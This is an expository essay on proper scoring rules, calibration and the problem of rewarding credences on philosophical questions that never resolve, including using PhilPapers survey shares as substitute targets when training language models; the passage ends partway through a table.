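# Rewarding calibrated credences on philosophical questions that never resolve

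## Credences, calibration and proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability once the answer is known. For example, if a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 percent, the formula computes a score from that forecast and whether it rains. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they state exactly what they believe. Weather services, forecasting tournaments and, more recently, researchers who train AI language models have used proper rules to encourage honest and well-judged confidence.

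All of these uses require that the answer eventually becomes known. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, and the question has no scheduled resolution. People still hold opinions on it with more or less confidence, and a language model will state a confidence if asked. Presumably some of these opinions are better judged than others, but rewarding the better ones would require a substitute for the missing answer. Candidates include the distribution of expert opinion, the reports of other participants, the consistency of a reporter's opinions with one another, their stability when new arguments arrive, and the reporter's record on questions that did get an answer. What these substitutes can do is easier to see after looking at the ordinary case, where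 the answer is available and the mathematics works.

### Credence, calibration and discrimination

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of a person who is 70 percent sure they switched off the gas. The *reporter* is the person or machine that states the credence. A question *resolves* when its answer becomes known and someone records it, so that a scorer can compare the credences with the answer.

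A credence of 0.7 in compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be real, measures how confident a person is that compatibilism is true. It does not mean that compatibilism is true in seven worlds out of ten, since the view is either true or false. A forecaster's probability of rain is likewise a measure of the forecaster's confidence. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), warn against calling a forecaster's probability the "true" one, since two forecasters can have different probabilities for the same event.

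*Calibration* is a property of a batch of credences. A reporter is calibrated if, among the claims to which they give credence x, the share that are true is x. Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. He wrote that if someone is always going to think the same way about yellow toadstools, their best degree of belief that one is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

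*Discrimination* is the extent to which a reporter gives higher credences to true claims than to false ones. A reporter can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all. The simplest score for showing this numerically is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and the score for a batch of claims is the average of their individual scores.

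Ada and Ben each assign credences to the same ten claims, five of which are true, and the penalty for each credence is the square of its error. Ada assigns 0.5 to every claim. She is calibrated, because half of the claims are true, and her penalty is 0.5² = 0.25 per claim. Ben assigns 0.8 to five claims, of which four are true, and 0.2 to the other five, of which one is true, so he is also calibrated. He is off by 0.2 on eight claims, for a penalty of 0.04 each, and by 0.8 on two, for a penalty of 0.64 each. His total penalty is 1.6, an average of 0.16 per claim. Ben's average is lower than Ada's because his credences help distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

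The Brier score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. Uncertainty is the score of someone who states the overall share of true claims every time. It is 0.25 here and depends only on the questions. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated credence and the share of claims at that credence that turned out true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall share. (Merkle and Hartman count the "yes" and "no" sides of each question separately, so their figures for yes-or-no questions are twice the ones here.) Two more reporters on the same ten claims show how the parts trade off.

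| Reporter | Credences | Miscalibration | Discrimination term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.8 or 0.2, right four times in five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 1 where Ben says 0.8, 0 where he says 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Dev | 0.2 where Ben says 0.8, 0.8 where he says 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Carla is overconfident but still scores better than the perfectly calibrated Ada, because Carla can separate likely true claims from likely false ones. Dev separates the claims as sharply as Ben does but gives the higher credence to the group with the smaller share of true claims. The discrimination term measures only how much the two groups differ in that share, so Dev's whole penalty appears in the miscalibration term.

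The uncertainty term varies with the questions, so a score means little by itself. A Brier score of 0.16 is good on these ten claims but would be poor on ten claims that nearly everyone can get right.

### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

The score goes back to the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters would game the scoring scheme, because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to do this. His example used ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecast of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. Brier summed over both rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and those figures are 0.095 and 0.21 on the scale used here.

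The proof that the score does what he wanted is short. Let p be the reporter's actual credence and r the number they report. By their own lights the claim is true with probability p, in which case they lose (1 − r)², and false with probability 1 − p, in which case they lose r². The loss they expect is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the term (r − p)² depends on the report. It is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 adds (0.2)² = 0.04, which raises the expected loss to 0.25. Reporting 0.5 raises it by the same amount.

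The other term, p(1 − p), is the loss that even an honest reporter expects, and it shrinks as p moves towards 0 or 1. So the rule gives reporters a reason to find things out as well as to be honest. Research that moves a reporter from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts their expected loss from 0.25 to 0.21. The proof does not require p to be a good credence, though. A reporter with silly opinions also expects to do best by stating them, and identifying those opinions as silly requires the actual outcomes of many questions.

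### Other rules, proper and improper

The other widely used rule is the *logarithmic score*. The loss is −log r if the claim is true and −log(1 − r) if it is false. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which holds only at r = p, so this rule is also proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats near-certainty. Reporting 0.99 for a false claim gives a Brier loss of 0.98, and reporting 0.999 gives 0.998. The logarithmic losses for the same reports, using natural logarithms, are 4.6 and 6.9, and the loss for reporting full certainty in a false claim is infinite.

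Propriety is easy to lose. The most natural score of all might be the plain distance between credence and outcome, with no squaring. Under this *linear score* the expected loss is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r,

which is a straight line in r. If p is above one half the line slopes down all the way to r = 1, and if p is below one half the best report is 0. The rule pays for exaggeration, and it pays most for the most extreme exaggeration available. Here is what a reporter who believes 0.7 should expect to lose under each rule:

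| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The linear score can even favour incoherent credences. Suppose exactly one of three rival theories is true. A reporter who gives each theory a credence of 1/3 loses 2/3 on the true one and 1/3 on each false one, for a total of 4/3. A reporter who gives all three a credence of zero loses only 1, whichever theory is true, despite in effect being certain that none of them is. Under the Brier score, the first reporter loses 2/3 and the second loses 1, so the coherent credences score better.

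Ramsey's toadstool example also shows the problem with the linear score. Suppose two claims out of three are true and a reporter must give all three the same credence. The reporter gets the best Brier score by reporting 2/3, as Ramsey would recommend, but the best linear score by reporting 1. Williams and Pettigrew have proved a general result about measures of inaccuracy that add up claim by claim and vary continuously with the credence. Among these, the strictly proper measures are exactly those on which the calibrated credence always scores best in this test.

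A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if reporting the reporter's true credence gives a higher expected score than any other report, and merely proper if no other report gives a higher one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of a rule that gives a score of 1 if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. A reporter with a credence of 0.7 expects the same score from reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99, so the rule encourages them to reveal which outcome they think is more likely, but not how likely they think it is.

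There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. A method for constructing all of them goes back to a 1971 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, and Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous. If we flip the sign, so that losses become rewards, we can plot the reward that an honest reporter expects against their credence p. For the Brier score this is −p(1 − p), a curve that dips in the middle. The tangent to the curve at some other report r has a height at p equal to the reward the reporter expects from believing p and saying r. A curve that bends upwards everywhere lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so lying always lowers the expected reward. At 0.7 the Brier curve is at −0.21, and the tangent drawn at 0.9 is below it at −0.25, which are the figures from the worked example. Any other curve that bends upwards everywhere yields another strictly proper rule.

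A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for forecasters who want to maximize their expected score, but a leaderboard can easily give them a different goal. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters who believe an event has probability 0.8 and 0.9, and who compete for a single prize that goes to the better score. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has probability 0.2. If the first forecaster instead reports a probability above 0.9 while the other stays honest, they win if the event happens, which raises their own estimate of their chance of winning to 0.8.

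Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic score to *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992, a reprint of a 1952 paper), which proposed a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. Proper scoring rules now serve as training rewards for language models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score, and *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score, keeping credences slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the loss stays finite.

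### Where the outcome enters

For a single claim, the Brier score is

(x − r)²,

where r is the report and x is the outcome, 1 or 0. The reporter supplies r. Somebody else has to supply x. In Brier's paper x came from looking at whether it had rained, and in the work of Damani and colleagues it comes from comparing the model's answer with a correct answer on file.

Now suppose the claim is compatibilism and the report is 0.7. The loss is 0.09 if compatibilism is true and 0.49 if it is false, and one of these is the correct loss. Philosophers who use the Brier score to measure accuracy define it for every way the world might be, whether or not anyone can find out which way it is. The proof of propriety also still holds, because it averages over the reporter's own belief and doesn't depend on the actual value of x. If someone were going to pay the reporter based on the true answer, the reporter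 would maximize their expected payment by reporting honestly. But nobody can work out the payment, so a reporter who exaggerates loses nothing, and a careless one never gets the feedback that would reveal the carelessness.

The scorer can't solve this by averaging the two possible losses, weighted by the reporter's own credence. The average loss for a report of r is r(1 − r), which is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.09 for 0.9 and zero for complete certainty, so it rewards exaggeration just as the linear score does. Replacing x with any other number changes what the reporter has reason to predict.

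With x blank, it is also impossible to break down the score, because uncertainty, miscalibration and discrimination all require a count of how many claims were true. The stated probabilities still show what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, which is how concentrated those probabilities are. For yes-or-no claims, this means how close they are to 0 or 1. Ben and Dev are equally sharp, since each says 0.8 five times and 0.2 five times. Without the answers, nobody can tell which of them should get the 0.16 and which the 0.52.

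## What calibration can mean when no answer is ever recorded

An outcome can be missing for at least four reasons. The answer may come too late, it may exist but be impossible to check, there may be no fact of the matter, or the question may be badly posed. Whether it makes sense to talk about a correct credence depends on which reason applies.

### Four reasons a question may not resolve

Some questions are answered only after everyone who had a credence about them has died. In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognize the shapes by sight alone on gaining vision. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues tested five young people in India soon after operations that gave them sight. They did little better than chance at matching a shape they saw with one they had felt. Philosophers still argue about whether the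 experiment settled Molyneux's question, but suppose it did. Then someone in 1690 who gave "no" a credence of 0.8 had a Brier loss of 0.04 all along, though nobody could calculate it for three centuries. The idea of a correct credence still makes sense in this case, but any reward for it has to wait until the answer is known.

Other answers exist but nobody can check them. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives examples of things people know but can't verify, such as that stars too far away for us ever to see again still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with every sign of age. Each claim is either true or false, so a correct credence makes sense for these too. The examples show that an unverifiable claim can deserve a lot of confidence. They are less helpful for compatibilism, because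 hardly anyone seriously believes the universe appeared five minutes ago, while philosophers who know all the arguments about free will still disagree.

In other cases there may be no fact to find. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to the question of whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. If there isn't, the outcome x in the Brier score is undefined, and a credence in the claim has no meaning without a convention for such cases. Suppose a reporter gives 0.6 to there being a fact about the pigs and, if there is one, 0.9 to the experiments being wrong. If the scorer cancels the score when there is no fact, the expected loss from reporting r is 0.6 × [(r − 0.9)² + 0.09], and the best report is 0.9. If the scorer instead records the outcome as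 0 when there is no fact, the reporter expects a recorded 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the best report is 0.54.

A different problem arises when a question is too ambiguous to have a correct credence. William James described a man walking around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The question is whether the man goes around the squirrel. He does if that means being north of it, then east, south and west. He doesn't if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. Each of these clearer questions has a correct credence, close to 1 for the first and close to 0 for the second, but the original question has none. Reporting 0.5 on it would wrongly suggest ignorance about the man or the squirrel.

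A scorer often can't tell which of these reasons applies. The question of whether compatibilism is true might have an answer that nobody can check, or the answer might depend on which meaning of "free will" is intended. The logical positivists held that a claim about the world was meaningless if nobody could verify it even in principle, so they would have dismissed the question of the five-minute universe as badly posed. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers now plausibly know that positivism is false, but no observation resolved that question either.

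### Credences in claims that could not have been otherwise

Giving a philosophical claim a credence like 0.7 is puzzling even when the claim is clear and has an answer. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Whether this theory is correct or incorrect, it presumably couldn't have been otherwise. Some philosophers think the same about physicalism, the view that everything is physical. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. It is natural to expect a reasoner with unlimited time and skill, and all the relevant evidence, to give these philosophical claims a credence of 0 or 1 too.

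Someone whose credence in utilitarianism is 0.7 expects a higher Brier loss from reporting 1 than from reporting 0.7. This holds even though 1 has a lower loss than 0.7 in every possible world if utilitarianism is necessarily true, and 0 does if it is necessarily false. They can't use that fact to choose a report unless they already know which case they are in.

The statistician Leonard Savage noticed the same problem in arithmetic. A person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit first to follow the theory of probability strictly, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) responds by counting something as possible for a person if the person doesn't know it to be false. People don't know everything that follows from what they know, so someone who hasn't calculated the digit can treat all ten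 values as possible and give each a credence of 0.1. I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score, had a similar idea that he came to call dynamic probability, meaning a probability that can change because a person has thought more, without any new observations. In chess, for example, the rules and the position already determine the result of perfect play, but a player with ten minutes left has to estimate it.

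Hacking and Good make room for intermediate credences in necessary truths, but they don't tell us whether 0.7 is a better credence in utilitarianism than 0.2. In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) set a standard that separates good credences from bad ones, at least in mathematics. The standard uses an imaginary market with a share for every sentence of arithmetic. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's credence is the price at which it will buy or sell. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process produces proofs one after another. The reasoner meets the standard if no reasonably fast computer program can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices with a limited amount at risk.

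Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this standard and proved that it has many other desirable properties. For example, if no fast method can predict the late digits of π, the credence it assigns to "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 as n grows. The algorithm is much too slow to use, and the guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't certify any particular credence today. But they do show that a credence of 0.1 in a necessary truth or falsehood can meet an exact standard.

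The standard works because proofs keep arriving, and a trader who spots a bad price eventually makes money from it. Some sentences of arithmetic can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. Their prices settle strictly between 0 and 1, and no proof ever shows whether those prices were good. Philosophers have no process that steadily proves or refutes moral theories, so a bad credence in utilitarianism can survive indefinitely.

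### Calibration over a class of claims

The digits of π also suggest what calibration could mean for necessary claims. If someone gives a credence of 0.1 to each of a thousand claims that a particular digit is a 7, and about a hundred of those claims are true, they are close to calibrated, even though none of the claims could have turned out differently. Similarly, a reporter with a credence of 0.7 in utilitarianism could be calibrated if 70 percent of all the claims they assign that credence are true.

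The difficulty is deciding which claims go into the batch. Suppose a reporter gives 0.7 to 100 claims. Eighty are factual claims that later resolve, and 60 of those are true. The other 20 are philosophical claims, and 10 are true. The reporter is perfectly calibrated on the whole batch, since 70 of the 100 claims are true, but is slightly underconfident on the factual claims, 75 percent of which are true, and badly overconfident on the philosophical ones, 50 percent of which are true. A scorer who sees only the factual claims would conclude that the reporter should be more confident.

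Restricting the batch to philosophy doesn't help much. A reporter could give 0.5 to both compatibilism and its denial, and do the same for every other philosophical question. As long as each question has an answer, exactly half of these claims are true, so the reporter is certain to be calibrated without having thought about any of them. Here we can verify calibration without resolving any question, but it is worthless because the reporter has zero discrimination, meaning the credences don't separate true claims from false ones at all.

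Garrabrant and colleagues avoid having to choose a class. For any sequence of sentences that a fast procedure can pick out, the average probability their reasoner assigns matches the share of true sentences in the long run, provided that the answer to each sentence becomes available before the next one comes up. That would rule out the reporter who is calibrated overall but overconfident about philosophy, because "philosophical claims" is an easy class to pick out. But it would need the answers to those claims, which we don't have.

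### Whether a language model has credences

We usually assume that a person who says "0.7" has a degree of confidence that the number is meant to express, but it is less clear that a language model does. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence generally mean it literally, and that it is at least plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Researchers can train a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity, with better than chance accuracy, whether a sentence is true. The model therefore carries some information about truth, but Keeling and Street point out that this information need not take the form of belief, let alone a degree of belief.

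Even if models have credences, the usual methods of measurement may not find them. The simplest method is to ask the model for its credence. But a model generates text partly at random, so it could have stated a different number. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model names the same director for a film in 95 out of 100 attempts, the researcher infers a credence of about 0.95. A third method is to read the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next word.

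Counting answers and reading off probabilities both depend on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely next words. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the model's internal score for "yes" is one unit higher. At temperature 1 the probability of "yes" is e/(1 + e), or 0.73. At temperature 0.5 it is 0.88, and at temperature 2 it is 0.62. Presumably, changing the temperature doesn't change the model's opinion. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1, the usual setting in training, is the least arbitrary choice, but they still see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should match the model's credences.

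A model's probability for a word can also differ from its probability for the claim that word expresses. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same claim, so a researcher might add up their probabilities. But it is unclear how to count "probably", which itself expresses a degree of confidence. A model can also give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently. That seems likely to matter more in philosophy than in questions about film directors, since philosophers often disagree about whether two wordings mean the same thing.

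Developers can train a model with a scoring rule without settling whether there are beliefs behind the numbers it states. The training improves the average score of those numbers either way. But the developers can't conclude that a well-calibrated model is being honest. Keeling and Street quote researchers who trained a model to state its confidence in words, and who warned that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

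### What developers want from models on contested questions

Imitating people might be a fault or the goal. Carlsmith distinguishes correct philosophy from "human-like" philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. The two could be the same. But if there is no objectively correct way to extend a concept like honesty or manipulation to a strange new case, people may still care a lot that AI systems extend it the way humans would. Carlsmith expects very advanced systems to be capable of human-like philosophy, and thinks the harder problem will be getting them to do it.

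This affects what a substitute for the answer needs to do. If the aim is correct philosophy, philosophers' opinions matter only as evidence about the truth. Carlsmith notes that we can observe where a consensus forms, but that whether it is right is a separate question. If the aim is human-like philosophy, human opinion is closer to being the target. Even then, a survey records what people think today, not what they would endorse on reflection, and different people might endorse different things. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truth depends on our attitudes, AI systems should find it easier to discover, because what we would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. That seems right for short, simple reflections, but nobody knows how to run long ones.

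Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values that the company wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to handle moral uncertainty and disagreement with skill and judgment. The blogger rickmossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, quotes guidance that Claude can try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" (metaethical positions are views about what morality is). But the company is more interested in practice than in theory. It hopes that Claude, like a human, can be ethical without first resolving the difficult philosophical questions, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude is also subject to a norm of reticence, which Lawfare describes as presenting balanced perspectives instead of advocating. Anthropic admits that its framework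 is not fully neutral between philosophical positions.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company wants its models to approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they'd like to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose". OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

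Much of this guidance is about what a model should say. A model with a credence of 0.8 in compatibilism could follow it by explaining both sides fairly and stating its credence only when asked. The line about calibrated uncertainty, however, is about how confident the model should be. Developers can't check a model's calibration on metaethical positions, so a score that rewards calibration would have to compare the model's credences with something other than the truth.

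### What a score against a substitute pays for

A *substitute target* is whatever a scorer uses in place of the missing outcome. Call it t, a number from 0 to 1. The reporter may not know in advance what t will be, so let m be the value they expect on average. Under the Brier score, a reporter who states r expects to lose

(r − m)² + the variance of t.

The variance measures how uncertain the reporter is about the target, and the report doesn't affect it, so the best report is r = m. The logarithmic score has the same best report. The loss against a target t is −t log r − (1 − t) log(1 − r), so the expected loss is −m log r − (1 − m) log(1 − r). This is the ordinary expected logarithmic loss with m in place of the credence, and its minimum is at r = m.

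The reporter's credence in the claim itself, p, doesn't appear in either formula. The score is still proper, but it elicits a forecast of the target. If the target is a number in a published table, the best report is that number, which the reporter can look up without having a view about free will.

The credence p can still matter indirectly, if the reporter thinks that the target depends on the truth. Suppose a reporter hasn't seen any survey, and expects 60 percent of philosophers to accept compatibilism if it is true and 50 percent if it is false. Then

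m = 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p.

A reporter with p = 0.2 should report 0.52, and one with p = 0.9 should report 0.59, so a strong disagreement about free will produces only a small disagreement about philosophers. A scorer who knew the 60 and 50 percent figures could rescale the reports to recover p, and some methods of scoring reporters against one another use corrections of this kind. Once the survey is public, though, every reporter has the same m, so rescaling can't recover their differences about free will.

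The choice of target also matters when the data stay the same. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 59 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward compatibilism. This fraction is the *expert share*. A scorer could use 0.59 as the target. Or the scorer could use the majority verdict, recording 1 because more than half of the philosophers favoured the view. Or the scorer could pick one of the surveyed philosophers at random and record 1 if that person favours compatibilism and 0 otherwise. Here is what an incompatibilist with a credence of 0.3 in compatibilism, who has read the survey, should expect to lose under the Brier score:

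| Scored against | Report 0.3 | Report 0.59 | Report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, if someone could supply it | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| The expert share | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |
| One philosopher picked at random | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| The majority verdict | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0 |

The honest report, 0.3, is best only in the top row. When reports are scored against the expert share or a random philosopher, the best report is 0.59. When they are scored against the majority verdict, the best report is 1, even though the reporter thinks the view is probably false. A reporter who hadn't read the survey but expected a share of about 0.59, give or take 0.05, would put the chance of a majority at roughly 96 percent, so their best report under the majority verdict would be 0.96.

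The same choice arises when developers train a model on many such questions. Training against majority verdicts would push the model towards near-certainty wherever it could guess the majority, including on questions where four philosophers in ten disagree. If developers instead trained it to match the share of experts who hold each view, it would learn to give credences as divided as the profession, even where the profession has misjudged the arguments. A model could score very well under either method, but its score wouldn't measure how well it had judged the arguments.

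### Two tests for a substitute

The first test of a substitute is whether the target tracks truth, meaning that it tends to be higher when a claim is true than when it is false, like the 60 and 50 percent in the example above. Those figures were one reporter's guess. Estimating them properly requires claims we already know to be true or false, so for philosophy, the evidence has to come from other subjects or from the few philosophical questions that have been settled.

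The other test is whether people get their best expected score by reporting their actual credence, as they do when a strictly proper rule scores reports against the truth. Scoring against the published expert share fails this test for everyone whose credence isn't 0.59.

A substitute can do well on one test and badly on the other. If the majority of philosophers were right nine times out of ten, their verdict would do very well on the truth test, but a dissenter with an excellent new argument would still score worse by reporting what they believe. The honesty test is also harder to apply to language models than to people, because it compares the reported number with a credence. If Keeling and Street's doubts are justified and a model has no credence apart from the number it states, only the truth test applies to it.

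## Scoring against the distribution of expert opinion

The figure of 59 percent for compatibilism comes from the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. The survey is a natural starting point for a scorer who wants to know what share of experts hold each view, because it covers 100 questions and its respondents work in philosophy departments. But a scorer can derive quite different targets from the same answers, and needs further argument to get from any of them to a sensible credence.

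### The 2020 survey

*What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) describes a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments answered 30 questions. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a second survey, including people outside the English-speaking countries who publish in English, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. Everyone got 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from another 60. They could then answer the remaining 50, and 925 people answered all 100.

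The questions are short. One reads, in full, "Free will: compatibilism, libertarianism, or no free will?" (Libertarians about free will think that we have it and that determinism is therefore false.) Respondents could accept or lean toward one or more views, say they were undecided, write in an alternative, or skip the question.

Three questions in the table below need explanation. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The question in normative ethics is what makes acts right. Consequentialists base their answer on an act's results, deontologists on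 duties, and virtue ethicists on good character.

These are the percentages of respondents who accept or lean toward each view in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. They leave out people who skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it.

| Question | Accept or lean toward | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism 59, libertarianism 19, no free will 11 | 1,758 |
| God | Atheism 67, theism 19 | 1,770 |
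| Mind | Physicalism 52, non-physicalism 32 | 1,733 |
| Trolley problem | Switch 63, don't switch 13 | 1,736 |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39, one box 31 | 1,071 |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37, deontology 32, consequentialism 31 | 1,741 |

### From a row of results to a reward

Suppose a scorer wants to reward a model's credence that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The scorer could use the fraction of philosophers who favour two boxes as the target for the Brier score.

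The count is 418, but it is unclear what to divide it by. Of the 1,785 people who completed the survey, 714 skipped this question or said they weren't familiar enough with it, and about 30 percent of the rest gave some "other" answer. A scorer could defend any of the four targets below, which are listed with the loss for a model that reports 0.39.

| How the scorer counts | Target for two boxes | Loss for reporting 0.39 |
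|---|---|---|
| Divide by everyone who completed the survey | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Divide by everyone who answered this question | 0.39 | 0 |
| The same, but count "other" as half a vote | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Divide by everyone who chose one box or two | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Two-boxing is a minority view on the first two counts and a majority view on the last two. Dividing by everyone who answered treats an undecided person exactly like one who rejects two-boxing, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Counting "other" as half a vote is fair to the undecided, but odd for people who think the question has no right answer. The question about the pigs raised the same difficulty.

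Respondents could choose more than one answer, which causes a different problem. Virtue ethics has the support of 37 percent of respondents if we include people who also favoured a rival theory, but only 25 percent favoured it alone. The first figure seems right for the claim that virtue ethics gets something important right, and the second fits better with the claim that virtue ethics is correct and its rivals aren't. The PhilPapers figure for "other" on this question is 34 percent because it includes everyone who endorsed a combination. Without those people it falls to 18 percent, so a scorer who drops "other" answers needs to know whether they are included.

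Scoring against the inclusive figures can even reward incoherent credences. On the question of which aim of philosophy is the most important, the inclusive shares for truth or knowledge, understanding, wisdom, happiness, and goodness or justice add up to 164 percent. At most one of these can be the most important aim, so coherent credences in the five add up to no more than 1. But if a model is given a Brier score against each inclusive share, it scores best by reporting credences that add up to 1.64. Using the exclusive shares avoids this but leaves out more than a third of the respondents to that question.

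Finally, a scorer has to decide whether leaning toward a view counts as much as accepting it. The two count equally in the shares above. The survey website also offers scores that give a philosopher 1 for accepting a view, 0.75 for leaning toward it, 0.5 for an "other" answer, 0.25 for leaning against it and 0 for rejecting it. Suppose 60 philosophers out of 100 favour a view and 40 oppose it. If the 60 accept it and the 40 reject it, the weighted score is 0.60. If they all merely lean, it is 0.55. If the 60 lean toward the view and the 40 reject it, the score is 0.45, so the target is below one half even though a majority favours the view.

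In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept a common complaint that the answer options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. They had tried to address this by allowing combinations and alternative answers, but now think they should have made those options more prominent. This is less of a problem for sociologists, who can publish all the counts side by side, than for a scorer, who has to choose one count, because the model will learn whatever that choice rewards.

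People who answered the survey may also differ from those who didn't. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to respond than historians of philosophy, for instance. Reweighting the answers by specialty and gender usually makes little difference, and changes support for compatibilism by less than a percentage point. The largest change is in support for the claim that true contradictions are impossible, which drops from 54 to 45 percent.

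### Why an expert share is not a credence

Even if we settle all of this and agree that 60 percent of philosophers favour some view, it doesn't follow that we should have a credence of 0.6 in it. The share of philosophers who favour a view doesn't measure how confident they are, so the same share is compatible with very different states of opinion. If every philosopher has a credence of 0.55 in a view, they might all lean toward it, which gives an expert share of 1. If 60 percent are certain the view is true and the rest are certain it is false, the share is 0.6, although nobody has a credence near 0.6.

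There is also the question of what an outsider should conclude from the votes. Suppose a view is either true or false, and an outsider begins with even odds. Each philosopher votes for the correct side with probability a, independently of the others. A vote in favour then multiplies the odds that the view is true by a/(1 − a), and a vote against divides them by the same amount. If the view wins by k votes, the final odds are

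(a/(1 − a))^k.

With 100 voters split 60 to 40, k is 20. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, the odds are (0.55/0.45)^20, or about 55 to 1, which gives a credence of 0.98.

Now suppose the 100 philosophers learned the subject from five teachers, with 20 students each, and all of them kept their teacher's opinion. The split is still 60 to 40, but it contains only five independent votes, three against two. Then k is 1, the odds are 0.55 to 0.45, and the credence should be 0.55.

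A majority for a view could also be evidence against it. Experts may be right less than half the time, as most people are on trick questions, where a tempting mistake leads them to the same wrong answer. If each of the 100 experts is independently right 45 percent of the time, a 60 to 40 split in favour of a view should leave the outsider with a credence of 0.02 in it.

| Voters | Chance that each is right | Expert share | Credence in the majority view |
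|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent, split 60 to 40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
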